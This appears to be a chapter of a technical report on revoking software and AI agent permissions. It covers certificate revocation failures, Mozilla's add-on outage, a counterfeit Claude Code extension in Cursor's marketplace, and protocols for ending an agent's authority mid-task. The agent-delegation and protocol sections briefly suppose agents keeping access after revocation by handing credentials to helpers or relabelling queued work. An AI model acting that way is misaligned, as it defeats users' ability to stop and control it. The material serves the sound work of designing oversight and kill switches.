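If a device can't complete the check, it can either run the code anyway (soft failure) or refuse to run it (hard failure). Soft failure lets an attacker keep revoked malware running by blocking the connection to the server. With hard failure, a broken server can stop harmless software everywhere, and people without an internet connection can't open their apps. Kim and colleagues note that under the industry's code-signing rules, a machine that can't check a certificate should err on the side of caution and treat the program as unsigned.

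Apple chose soft failure for Macs, but many people still could not open their apps on 12 November 2020. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple updates for every Mac* (2020) traces this to a failure of Apple's OCSP service, one of several Apple services that broke down that day. According to Daring Fireball (2020), Apple had designed the check to let apps run when a Mac was offline, but apparently had not prepared for a server that was reachable but didn't respond. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem, as did blocking the connection to Apple's server, according to a developer quoted by The Next Web.

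Leaving the connection blocked would have been dangerous. The Eclectic Light Company's *Checks on executable code in Catalina and Big Sur* (2020) warns that a Mac that skips the check could run known malware whose certificate Apple has already revoked. EFF gives the same reason why Apple did not turn the checks off after the failure.

On 16 November, Apple announced that it had stopped logging the internet addresses of Macs that made these checks. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) also quotes three promises for the following year: an encrypted protocol, strong protection against server failure, and a way for users to opt out. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reported no further announcement about any of them. In March 2023, The Eclectic Light Company reported that Apple had still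 not provided the opt-out.

An agent platform can set a time limit on the check to avoid the failure Apple had. If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, the agent can rely on the last answer it received. Once that answer is more than a day old, the agent could hold outgoing mail but continue to search and save drafts. This would limit the disruption, but a dishonest server could still copy whatever the agent finds. An employer with sensitive mail might therefore prefer to stop searches too.

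### Late and incomplete revocation on Windows

Even a perfect revocation check can't catch a certificate that the authority hasn't yet revoked. Kim and colleagues collected revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded 2,617 newly revoked certificates. They linked 254 of these to malware. Authorities revoked those 254 an average of 171.4 days after the signed malware was first seen, and the longest delay was 1,553 days. Industry rules normally give authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after they learn of the abuse.

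The median delay was 38 days, which is a better guide to a typical case than the average because a few very long delays raise the average. Both figures make the process look better than it was, because the sample leaves out certificates that authorities never revoked.

Authorities can't act on malware that nobody has reported to them. To estimate how much was going unnoticed, Kim and colleagues used a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals. If one source knows of *n*₁ certificates that have signed malware, another knows of *n*₂, and *p* appear in both, then:

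estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *p*

For example, if the sources contain 100 and 60 certificates and share 20, the estimated total is 300, of which the sources together contain only 140. In the study, which used Symantec and VirusTotal, the estimated total averaged 2.74 times the number of abused certificates in the two sources combined, so almost two-thirds were missing from both. The true missing share was probably higher, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

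The authority also has to choose the date from which a revocation applies. Suppose an attacker steals the mail company's key and signs malware on 10 March, and the company notices on 1 April. If the authority revokes the certificate from 1 April, the malware remains valid because its timestamp is earlier. If the authority revokes it from the day of issue, the malware stops working, but so does every harmless program the company has signed with that certificate. Kim and colleagues found 62 certificates with the wrong date, which left 402 malicious files valid.

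Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) had already identified this problem and proposed hard revocation, which means revoking a certificate from its date of issue. This makes sense for a certificate that an attacker obtained under a false name, since it would break few legitimate programs. For a stolen key, the authority has to weigh blocking undiscovered malware against breaking software that people rely on.

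Some revocations never reached users' machines. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates that didn't include an address where machines could check whether they had been revoked. Another 19 appeared as revoked on the authority's list but as valid on its OCSP server, so the result depended on which one a machine checked. Authorities had also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists, in some cases because the certificates had expired. This was a mistake because a timestamped signature can outlast its certificate, so signed malware becomes valid again if the revocation disappears.

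Zhao and colleagues more recently reported two further difficulties. An authority has to sign its own lists and answers, and if the certificates it signs them with become invalid, it may be unable to revoke an abused certificate at all. Attackers who hold several certificates under similar names can also switch between them, and malware got around revocation this way in 315 documented cases.

An agent catalogue should therefore not rely on a certificate authority for an urgent block. The catalogue itself can ban the exact file or server address within minutes, then deal with the certificate once someone has worked out when the attacker got the key.

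### How Mozilla disabled Firefox add-ons by mistake

Mozilla requires a signature on every Firefox add-on that people install. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which links each add-on's own certificate to Mozilla's root. When that certificate expired just after 1:00 UTC on 4 May 2019, Firefox began disabling add-ons even though nobody had decided to withdraw them.

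The team that ran the signing system knew when the intermediate certificate would expire but, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), had reason to believe that Firefox ignored certificate expiry dates. After an earlier incident, Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but the browser still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The testing team did not know that it needed to test for this.

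Mozilla noticed the problem around when the certificate expired. It quickly sent out a change that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons, to protect users whose browsers had not yet rechecked them. Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so Mozilla created a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Existing add-ons became valid again as soon as Firefox received it.

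An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept its root key offline, and the first few attempts at a new certificate were not quite right. Mozilla began sending out the fix after just under nine hours. Most users received it 6 to 12 hours later.

Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, which limited the damage. If the checks were spread evenly, only about three-eighths of browsers that were always on would have checked during the nine hours before the fix. But the same delay would have left a malicious add-on running in the other five-eighths if Mozilla had been trying to disable one. With more frequent checks, a block would stop a malicious add-on sooner, but a mistaken block would also reach more users before it was fixed, so a platform that speeds up its kill switch also needs a faster way to reverse a block.

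Mozilla's quickest way to deliver the fix was a system for running experiments, which checked for changes every six hours. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) explains that the system reached only users who shared usage data. Some people had to turn on data sharing to get their add-ons back, and Mozilla then had to delete data it hadn't wanted. Over the following weeks, Mozilla released eight versions of the fix and six Firefox updates, partly to reach older versions of the browser and partly to correct mistakes in its earlier repairs. Some users also lost data that their add-ons had stored, and the new certificate could not restore it.

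### The counterfeit Claude Code extension

In October 2026, an attacker put a counterfeit extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. The extension was an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* and its later updates give this timeline, in US Pacific time:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October, about 2:27 am | The counterfeit became available |
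| 29 October, about 1:35 pm | Cursor removed it, then shut down the whole extension marketplace |
| 30 October | Cursor began notifying affected users and their administrators |
| 30 October, 11:30 am | Cursor updated its notice to clarify which versions were affected |
| 1 November | Cursor blocked the last activity it has seen from the attacker |
| 13 November | Cursor published a fuller account |

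Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of coding sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy the records, a few of which contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the online tools Cursor uses, and eventually obtained another credential that gave access to the marketplace's cache, the store of files it sends to users.

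The marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public catalogue, but the attacker put the counterfeit directly in Cursor's cache. Open VSX never had the malware, so even a perfect review there would have missed it.

The counterfeit extension tried to set up remote login for the attacker, but this failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. It still added the attacker's login key, sent the attacker details such as the username and public IP address, and installed a background program that tried to connect about once a minute.

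Cursor's response illustrates the five acts. Removing the counterfeit stopped new installations. Closing the marketplace also blocked every harmless extension in it, but gave Cursor time to confirm that the attacker had not altered any other extensions. Revoking Anthropic's credentials would not have helped, because the attacker had used one of Cursor's. Cursor replaced its own credentials and rebuilt the marketplace.

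Neither of Cursor's accounts mentions a way to disable installed copies remotely. But Cursor persuaded a cloud provider to shut down the attacker's server, which cut off every copy at once without touching users' machines. This worked because the malware depended on a single server. It would not have stopped malware that deletes files without contacting a server.

Users had to undo the rest. Cursor warned that the background program could keep running after the extension was uninstalled. The company supplied clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows and advised affected users to change any credentials that the machine could access.

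The first notice named only version 2.1.313. The updated notice, including Cursor's Japanese *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds 2.1.312. Someone with 2.1.312 could have read the first notice and concluded that she was safe. Running Cursor's test would have given her the right answer, because it looked for the attacker's key rather than a version number.

### How much faster detection would have helped

Cursor puts the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. The counterfeit was available for 11 hours and 8 minutes, so the average rate was at most:

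5,000 / 11.13 ≈ 450 users an hour

Cursor says it removed the counterfeit as soon as it was detected, so nearly all of that time passed before detection. If Cursor had detected the counterfeit in half the time, it would have spared up to 2,500 people. To keep the total below 500, it would have needed to act within about 67 minutes.

These figures assume a steady rate, which is unlikely. For example, editors may have updated the extension automatically when people started work. If 70% of the affected users had received the counterfeit in the first half of the period, halving the detection time would have spared only 1,500 of them.

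A simple comparison of the files in Cursor's cache with those on Open VSX might have found the counterfeit much sooner. A program that ran this comparison every ten minutes should have detected the difference after about 75 users had downloaded the counterfeit. The program would need to run on a separate system with different credentials, so that the attacker could not switch it off too.

A one-day wait before installing new versions might not have helped. The attacker replaced files in the cache, so if either version number belonged to a genuine release more than a day old, an editor could have installed the attacker's files without waiting.

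Faster removal would also not have helped people who already had the counterfeit. Even a kill switch that disabled every copy at 1:35 pm would have left the attacker's key and the background program on their machines.

### What agent catalogues can do to installed copies

The MCP Registry has the least direct control. When its maintainers remove a server, they mark the entry as "deleted" but normally leave its information available to other catalogues, which may then remove the server too. The mark lets a catalogue distinguish a withdrawn server from one that never existed, and warn the server's users. But a catalogue can ignore the mark, and an agent that already has the server's address can keep connecting to it.

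Claude Code's automatic updates could work as a partial kill switch. According to Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*, Claude Code updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces when it starts, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic could therefore replace a malicious plugin with a harmless version. An agent already running would keep the old plugin until the user reloaded plugins or restarted Claude Code. Automatic updates are off by default for other marketplaces, so a bad plugin could remain much longer.

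A Claude Code user can disable or uninstall a plugin. Removing a marketplace uninstalls every plugin she got from it. This is useful if she no longer trusts the marketplace, but excessive if only one plugin is bad. She can't change a plugin that her employer's administrator installed, so she has to rely on the administrator to act quickly.

The guide does not explain what happens to installed copies when Anthropic delists a plugin. Anthropic's directory terms let it remove software from its listings at any time and for any reason, but they don't mention installed copies. Anthropic should state what happens to them, because a user who hears that a plugin has been delisted may assume that her copy has stopped working.

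OpenAI's ability to withdraw an extension depends on the extension's type. ChatGPT calls a remote server on the user's behalf, so OpenAI could disable a malicious mail plugin for everyone by no longer calling its server. A workspace administrator can already disable an app for all staff. A plugin that a user installs by hand in Codex can include files on the user's computer, which OpenAI can't disable just by refusing to call a server.

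When ClawHub blocks or deletes a malicious skill, its folder stays on users' computers. Until someone deletes the folder or OpenClaw refuses to load it, an agent can keep following the skill's instructions.

A platform can stop a remote extension more easily than a local one, even though the remote one is harder to review. For local extensions, the agent itself should check a list of banned versions each time it starts and every hour while it runs. The hourly check matters most for agents that run continuously, since they may not restart for weeks.

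### A drill for the mail plugin

Saint-Andre and Miller found that unclear responsibilities and missing emergency contacts slowed Mozilla's response. A platform can discover such problems in advance by rehearsing a withdrawal on test machines. Suppose a researcher reports at 9:00 that version 2.3 of the mail plugin sends hidden copies of messages:

1. By 9:15, the reviewer on duty blocks new installs. She can do this alone, before confirming the report, because a mistake would do little harm.
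2. By 10:00, she tests the plugin with a new test mailbox. If she finds a hidden copy, she and someone from another team decide together whether to disable installed copies.
3. By 10:15, they issue a block that names the plugin's version and server address, so that the mail company's other products keep working. Agents that check hourly receive it by 11:15. The platform also asks the mail provider to cancel the plugin's access tokens.
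4. By noon, the platform contacts every affected user directly. It explains what the plugin did and when, how to check for damage, and what to change. Administrators receive a list of affected staff, and other catalogues receive the version and address.
5. The mail company receives the evidence at the same time as users, along with the name of someone who can reverse the decision and had no part in making it.

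The team should then rehearse a mistaken block, for example one where the "hidden copy" went to an archive address that the mailbox's owner had set up herself. The person handling the appeal should be able to lift the block through the same channel, and agents should receive the correction within an hour. Disabling the plugin must never delete its settings or stored data, so that both are intact when it is restored.

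The test machines should include the kinds that caused trouble for Mozilla and Apple: one with an old version of the agent, one whose owner doesn't share usage data, one that is offline, and one connected to a server that accepts requests but never responds. The team should record how long it takes to stop the plugin on each machine and to get it working again.

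## Ending an agent's authority while it is working

Cancelling a plugin's access tokens stops it from making new requests to the mail provider, but may not affect requests the provider has already accepted. Suppose the agent uses "send mail" at 16:00 to schedule a message to a supplier for 17:00. At 16:30, the user notices that the message quotes the wrong price, so she revokes the agent's access and sees a confirmation. At 17:00, the provider sends the message anyway.

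The service may be working as its designers intended. It checked the agent's permission when it accepted the message at 16:00, and they did not design it to check again before sending.

Whether revocation works here depends on where the message is waiting. If it is on the plugin's own server, that server has to present its token at 17:00, and the provider can refuse it. If the message is already in the provider's outbox, the provider can send it without another token. If the agent passed the job to a second agent with its own credentials, revoking the first agent's token may have no effect.

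In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list other things an agent can leave behind, including scheduled jobs, reservations, credentials for other programs, and webhooks (automatic calls from one service to another when something happens). All of these can have effects after the agent has stopped. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore proposes that revocation should stop pending automated work as well as invalidate credentials, and that users should be able to do both without closing the underlying account.

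### What the usual controls establish

| Control | What it establishes | What could still happen to the 17:00 message |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task | The other side received the request and may try to stop | The work may continue, or may already have finished |
| Ending the agent's process | One program is no longer running | The provider's outbox doesn't depend on that program |
| Revoking an OAuth token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | The provider may send accepted messages without checking the token again |
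| Using short-lived tokens | The token stops working by a known time | The provider may have accepted the message before that time |

Combining these controls doesn't necessarily close the gap. In Zhu and Wang's example, a controller gets a successful cancellation response, revokes the first token and detects that the local process has exited. But a remote queue has already accepted a message, so another program can still act on it.

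Revoking one token may also leave others in use. OAuth services often issue a refresh token, which a plugin can exchange for new access tokens. If the user revokes only the current access token, the plugin may be able to get another. She needs to revoke the whole grant, including any tokens the plugin has obtained for other programs.

### How long a token can outlive its revocation

A short-lived token is useful when nobody can reach a service to revoke access, because the token expires by itself. Until then, a service that doesn't recheck it with the issuer may keep accepting it. If *L* is the token's remaining life when the user revokes it and *c* is the time between checks, then:

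longest survival = the smaller of *L* and *c*

A 60-minute token that the service never rechecks can keep working for up to 60 minutes after it is revoked. If the service rechecks it every 5 minutes, the maximum delay is 5 minutes. For revocations at random times, the average delay is 30 minutes without rechecks and 2.5 minutes with them.

In the mail example, suppose the plugin receives a 60-minute token at 16:00 and the user revokes it at 16:30. The plugin could keep using the token until 17:00 without checks, or until 16:35 at the latest with them. An agent that sends a message every 20 seconds could send 90 more messages by 17:00, but only 15 by 16:35.

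More frequent checks create more work for the issuer. Checking a million active tokens every 5 minutes means about 3,300 checks a second. The issuer could instead give out 5-minute tokens and renew them, which would also end a revoked agent's access within 5 minutes. But if the renewal server failed, every agent would lose access in that time.

### What MCP and A2A promise

The Model Context Protocol makes support for cancelling an ordinary request optional. The agent sends a notification, which doesn't require a reply, so it may never learn whether the server stopped. Over a web connection, the Model Context Protocol (2026) treats closing the response stream as cancellation. It also recommends that the agent cancel a request that takes too long and stop waiting for the response. If a call to "send mail" times out, the agent therefore can't assume the message wasn't sent, and trying again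 could send it twice.

Longer jobs can use an extension in which the server returns a task number and the agent checks on progress. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, cancellation is cooperative, meaning that the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards, and may eventually show as completed.

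The extension also lets an agent delete its records of a task as soon as it asks to cancel. An agent handling mail shouldn't do this, because it needs the task number to find out what happened. Even a final status of "cancelled" leaves some doubt, since an agent sending ten invoices could have sent four before it stopped.

These rules may change. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension* moved tasks out of the core standard so they could develop separately, and the plan is to move them back once they are stable and widely used.

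Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for passing tasks between agents, including agents from different companies. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without access to each other's internals. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the calling agent sees a description of the other agent, a task number and the task's status, but not the other agent's tools or plans. Version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, returns an error if the caller tries to cancel a finished task, so the caller at least knows the cancellation came too late.

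Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on its service, says callers should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. But the absence of updates after a successful cancellation doesn't show that a message has left the queue.

Such weak promises are reasonable because, as Zhu and Wang point out, remote work may already have passed the point where anyone can stop it, so a standard can't guarantee an instant halt. The acknowledgement is still useful, as long as the agent's interface doesn't present it to the user as proof that everything has stopped.

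### When stopped work still takes effect

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. He wrote small programs that started an action, cancelled the run, and recorded whether the action still happened. In every framework, at least one configuration let an action take effect after the program had reported the cancellation.

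Python-based frameworks often run a slow tool on a separate thread, a line of work inside the same program. Cancelling the run stops the framework from waiting for the thread, but doesn't stop the thread. Khan also tested tools written so that Python could interrupt them, and these stopped cleanly in all three frameworks tested. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even the equivalent tool kept running. A user who clicks "cancel" can't tell which kind of tool she is stopping.

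Pausing an agent for approval can also leave other work running. Suppose the agent tries to message a new supplier and the accountant in the same step, and only the first message needs approval. The second can go out while the user is reading the approval prompt, so rejecting the first won't stop it. All five frameworks that could pause before an action allowed this. Khan also connected real models to unmodified frameworks, and in 215 of 1,200 runs an action went through while another was awaiting approval. He chose tasks that could trigger the problem, whereas on more natural tasks, models usually made one change at a time.

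The services that agents use can have similar gaps. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, deliberately held up work after a system had authorised it, then released the work after the system appeared to have stopped it:

| System | State before he released the work | Late effects | Late effects after his fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | The requester had lost permission | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
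| NATS, which passes messages between programs | The queue showed nothing stored or pending | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka, which stores streams of data | Every server in the test had applied the revocation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These figures show that a correct status report can be incomplete. In the Kafka test, every server had stopped accepting new requests under the old permission, but one request had already passed the permission check. Because Santos-Grueiro created the delays himself, the figures don't show how often late effects happen in ordinary use.

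The fixes acted at the last point where the system could still prevent the effect. The Kubernetes fix checked permission again just before saving the data. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro blocked new requests and delayed confirming the revocation until earlier requests had finished. Kafka could still complete authorised work in progress, but it no longer reported too early that access had ended.

The work may also change after approval. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent merge a proposed code change but doesn't let it specify which version someone reviewed, so the agent may merge a newer one. GitHub's programming interface can prevent this by requiring an exact version. A mail service could similarly tie approval to the exact text and recipients, so that nobody could edit the 17:00 message at 16:45 and send it under the original approval.

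### An intermediary that the user can switch off

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem decades before AI agents. In capability security, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and permits its use. Programs can copy capabilities and pass them on, which makes it hard for the resource's owner to find and withdraw every copy.

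A revocable intermediary avoids that search. The owner gives out a capability for a small program that forwards requests to the real resource. When she turns the program off, every copy of that capability stops working.

For the mail plugin, the intermediary would hold the mail provider's token, and the agent would have access only to the intermediary. The intermediary should also keep scheduled messages and pass each one to the provider only when it is due. Because the user revoked access at 16:30, the intermediary would discard the message to the supplier when it came due at 17:00.

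This arrangement works even if the mail provider can't recheck its own queue. However, the intermediary has to be running at 17:00, and it can read every message it handles. It also can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Zhu and Wang discuss the same limit with reference to *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro's earlier paper on temporary capabilities for coding agents. The system needs either to complete an in-progress request before the capability closes or to check it again immediately before it takes effect.

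### Authority that an agent passes on

Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another agent or service. For example, the mail agent might ask a second agent to match invoices against bank records. Ibrahim and Li argue that authority should narrow at each step, so the second agent might be able to search the Invoices folder but not send mail. OAuth doesn't handle long chains of delegation well, because they would need several nested tokens.

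Revoking a parent grant should normally end every grant derived from it. Otherwise, an agent could keep its access by giving a copy to a helper shortly before the user revoked the original. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adopts this rule, so that revocation invalidates the credentials of every agent further down the chain. A separate business dealing with one of those agents can refuse a revoked credential only once it learns of the revocation, and until then the agent may still look authorised.

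The rule needs an exception for agents that more than one person has authorised. Suppose the user and a colleague both rely on the invoice-matching agent. If the user's revocation shuts down every agent below hers, her colleague loses the service too. If it covers only agents at her company, it could miss a helper agent elsewhere whose authority came only from her.

*VERA* (2026) offers a precise rule for cases where any one valid chain of authority is enough. It treats the grants as a network *G*, with each grant *e* forming a link from one party to the next. An agent has authority if some chain of links connects it to a person who can grant it. Revoking *e* should affect:

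(agents connected in *G*) minus (agents still connected in *G* without *e*)

The invoice-matching agent is still connected through the colleague, so it keeps working for him. A helper connected only through the user loses its authority, even if another company runs it.

This calculation shows which agents may continue, but not what they have already queued or whether a shared agent is still doing a job for the user who revoked access.

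### A protocol for retiring one grant

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that covers both questions. It tracks the original grant, which they call the root, through all the agents and services that depend on it. With the mail plugin, it would work like this:

1. **Retire the root authority.** At 16:30, a central record marks version 1 of the user's grant as retired. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services that the shutdown has to cover and the jobs already moving between them.
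2. **Stop new grants.** The system refuses any attempt to create, extend or pass on authority under version 1. The agent can't get around the shutdown by issuing a new credential to a helper.
3. **Place a barrier at each service.** The mail provider learns of the shutdown and puts up its barrier at 16:31. From then on, it refuses any new action that depends on version 1. An action between 16:30 and 16:31 may still get through, and the provider has to record it.
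4. **Account for work in transit.** Every remaining job has to end, move to another valid authority, or have a receipt showing that a service committed to it before the barrier went up. Each transfer between services has its own number, so the system can match what one service sent with what another accepted or refused.
5. **Report the result.** The protocol reports that the shutdown is finished, not finished or unknown. A known job that can still act under the old grant means "not finished". If the mail provider doesn't respond and there is no other evidence of a live job, the result is "unknown".

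Without the transfer numbers in step 4, a job still travelling between two services could be missed, because the first service could correctly report that it had sent its last job and the second that its inbox was empty. Comparing totals wouldn't be reliable either, because a missing job and a duplicate could cancel out.

The protocol never changes "unknown" to "finished" just because time has passed, so a service that stays offline could prevent a final answer indefinitely. This is inconvenient, but a false confirmation could lead the user to stop looking for the message.

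A mail provider that wants revocation to stop scheduled messages has to make its final permission check at the time of sending. If it checks permission when a message is due, the barrier will stop the message at 17:00. If its last check was at 16:00, the protocol treats the message as committed before the shutdown. The protocol can then correctly report "finished" before the message is delivered, because "finished" means only that the old grant can't authorise anything new.

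### Sparing work that someone else authorised

The protocol records which authority each job is using and any other that would be enough to permit it. Suppose the user and her colleague have each authorised the agent to send a monthly report from a shared mailbox. The user revokes her authorisation while this month's report is queued under it.

The report can still go out under the colleague's grant, but only after a new permission check. The system confirms that his grant is current and covers the job, then switches the job to that grant in a single operation. The message and its recipients must stay the same. Without these conditions, an agent could keep using the user's authority by relabelling its work.

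If the report requires approval from both the user and her colleague, the agent has to stop working on it when either withdraws. If approval from one of them is enough, the agent can continue after the other withdraws. Zhu and Wang therefore record whether a combination of grants is "the user and her colleague" or "the user or her colleague."

### How the researchers tested it

The tests covered 17 cases on a local system, and all 17 produced the expected outcome. In the central comparison, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out:

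| Response to the scheduled action | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | The action went through in both cases |
| Root retired, but no barrier | The action went through in the one case tested |
| Root retired and barrier in place | The system refused the action in both cases |

The program had scheduled the action before any of these responses, so the comparison isolates the barrier's effect. The system also refused late actions after a restart and late actions from a program that had started before the shutdown and held outdated information. In two cases with missing evidence, it correctly returned "unknown". In another case, it preserved a job that had a second valid authority.

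The score of 17 out of 17 counts cases that matched their expected outcomes, not late actions that the protocol stopped. In the three cases without a barrier, the action was expected to get through. The researchers chose the cases and expected outcomes themselves, so the score shows that the software followed its design.

They then altered 44 records of test runs, for example by moving a transfer to after the shutdown, and recalculated the records' digital fingerprints so that these wouldn't reveal the changes. A separately written checker rejected all 44 because it also checked whether the recorded events could have happened in that order. This makes it harder to alter the evidence afterwards, but the checker couldn't detect a record that a mail provider had falsified when first creating it.

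The tests used no commercial service, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local file. The tests therefore don't show whether a real mail provider could add the barrier, how long it would take to activate, or whether an agent could bypass it.

Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol won't falsely report "finished" if certain assumptions hold. One is that the list of services and connections is complete. The proof wouldn't cover a forwarding rule that the plugin created through an unlisted service. Making that list may be the hardest part of using the protocol with agents that can discover new services as they work.

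### What revocation cannot undo

Once the supplier has read the wrong price, no barrier can undo that. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reversibility as a basic property of any delegated task. It contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and recommends stricter limits on sending.

Correcting the mistake is a new action that needs its own permission, so the agent can't send the supplier a correction under the grant the user has just revoked. She can write to the supplier herself, or allow the agent to send one message whose text she has approved. Zhu and Wang also keep such repairs separate from revocation, which doesn't trigger them automatically.

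The parties may also disagree about who is responsible for a message sent after revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the terms of the revocation determine the legal status of actions taken before and after it. For the mail plugin, those terms should state when revocation takes effect and how suppliers learn of it. Otherwise, a supplier could reasonably rely on a price that arrived from the company's usual address at 17:00.

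Some services offer neither a barrier nor a complete view of their unfinished work. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody outside such a service can always tell whether it has stopped, because a service with an empty queue could look exactly the same as one with a hidden delayed job. A user can reduce the risk by keeping the queue in an intermediary, or by using such a service only for work she can reverse.

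Checking every action adds a delay, but it can be small. Khan built an external gate that refuses actions from cancelled runs and holds back others while an agent is waiting for approval. It added about one millisecond to each change, or less than a third of a second over 300 messages. Checking with a distant server would take longer. The gate works only if every action goes through it, so developers have to close off all other routes, which is likely to be harder than tolerating the delay.

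The mail plugin could recheck permission every five minutes for searches and immediately before sending each message. After revocation, a search might continue for a few minutes and expose more private mail, but the plugin couldn't send new messages. A user with especially sensitive mail could also require a fresh check before every search.

When a user presses "stop", the system should show her what has stopped and what may still happen. At 16:30, for example, it could show that the agent can't start new work, but that one message is still due at 17:00 and the provider hasn't confirmed that it will hold the message. The notice should link to the outbox so that she can delete the message herself, since revoking the agent's access doesn't affect hers.

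## The power of those who grant and revoke permission

A platform that can switch off a deceptive mail plugin can also switch off a rival's plugin. Platforms usually defend this power as a safety measure, while their critics describe it as a business advantage, and the same rule can be both.

### The case for a strong central gatekeeper

The argument for letting one platform decide what may run has three premises:

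1. Users cannot judge code.
2. Harm arrives through open channels, which no gatekeeper checks.
3. Only a platform sees enough to act quickly.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Few of the Android users whom Felt and colleagues surveyed understood what permissions allowed, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But users know more than a platform does about what they need, and Cao and colleagues found that users were more likely to refuse requests they hadn't expected. When users do need an expert, an employer, a security company or an independent catalogue could check the mail plugin for them instead of the platform.

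The second premise is only partly true. Google found far more malware in sideloaded apps than on Google Play, though it hasn't explained how it counted. With agents, much of the known harm has come through gatekeepers' own channels. ClawHub listed the malicious skills that Koi found, but it had only just started scanning, so a defender of central control could reasonably call it an open channel. That argument is weaker for the counterfeit Claude Code extension, which came from Cursor's own marketplace.

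The third premise combines a claim about detecting harm with a claim about stopping it. A platform can often stop a harmful extension when nobody else can, but outsiders are often the first to notice one. Koi, Unit 42 and Zenity Labs all found malicious skills that were still available in catalogues. Nobody noticed the change to the Paperclip skills for three weeks, and a more powerful gatekeeper would not have shortened that time unless it had also checked the skills more closely.

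These premises support giving platforms a fast emergency stop and giving outside researchers enough data to know when a platform should use it. They don't show that a platform alone should decide what people can install.

### Safety rules and commercial rules

Critics object that central control serves the gatekeeper's business, can shut out lawful software, and lets a single failure affect everyone. Mozilla's expired certificate established the last point when it disabled add-ons across Firefox. Platforms publish their rules for listing extensions, so those rules are better evidence on the other two.

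| Listing rule | Safety reason | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a plugin may not conceal its behaviour or seek secrets | Strong, because malicious skills steal passwords this way | Little effect on honest publishers |
| OpenAI: a plugin's text may not steer the model towards it or away from others | Moderate, because an attacker could use such text to divert requests | Protects publishers from each other |
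| OpenAI: a plugin should do something that OpenAI's products can't already do | Weak, because a second mail tool is no more dangerous than the first | Protects OpenAI's features from competition |
| OpenAI: a plugin may sell only physical goods | Weak, because fraudsters can sell either kind | Publishers can't sell subscriptions inside ChatGPT |
| Anthropic: an extension may not move money without written permission | Strong, because payments can be hard to reverse | Anthropic chooses who may offer payments |
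| Anthropic: an extension may not generate images, video or audio with AI, except for design work, without written permission | Mixed, because such tools can produce convincing fakes but also harmless pictures | Keeps most media generators out of the directory |

A useful test of a catalogue's rule is whether it would still make sense if the catalogue's owner sold nothing else. The ban on concealed behaviour passes easily, but OpenAI's rule about built-in features mostly fails. That rule has some justification, because two similar tools can confuse a model that has to choose between them, but OpenAI could solve that problem by letting the user pick a default mail tool.

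The rule also applies after listing, since plugins must meet OpenAI's guidelines to remain available. If OpenAI added full mail handling to ChatGPT, the mail plugin could no longer meet the rule, even if its code stayed the same.

The rule on digital goods has some odd results. The mail company could sell printed stationery through its plugin, but not its own premium plan. It may explain that a feature needs a more expensive plan and link to a page describing the plans, but not to the checkout. OpenAI also forbids publishers from adding a surcharge for ChatGPT users or giving them a worse version of a feature than the one on the publisher's own site. Users benefit from that in the short term. A publisher may still run temporary discounts and promotions elsewhere, but it can't use a permanent surcharge to draw ChatGPT users back to its own site.

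Anthropic promises that listing is free and "never will be" pay-to-play. This helps small publishers, which could not outbid large ones for a place. Anthropic also promises one review process for everyone, with no faster track and no preferred connectors. However, it grants rare exceptions to its directory terms for strategic partners, which it chooses itself without taking applications. It also selects which connectors get the Verified label, which fits awkwardly with the promise of no preferred connectors.

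The ban on moving money, which Anthropic can lift by written permission, raises a similar problem. The ban has a good safety reason, but Anthropic publishes no criteria for lifting it. If one payment company gets permission and another doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the first is safer or just more useful to Anthropic. Published requirements, such as spending limits and human approval of each payment, would keep the protection and remove most of the suspicion of favoritism.

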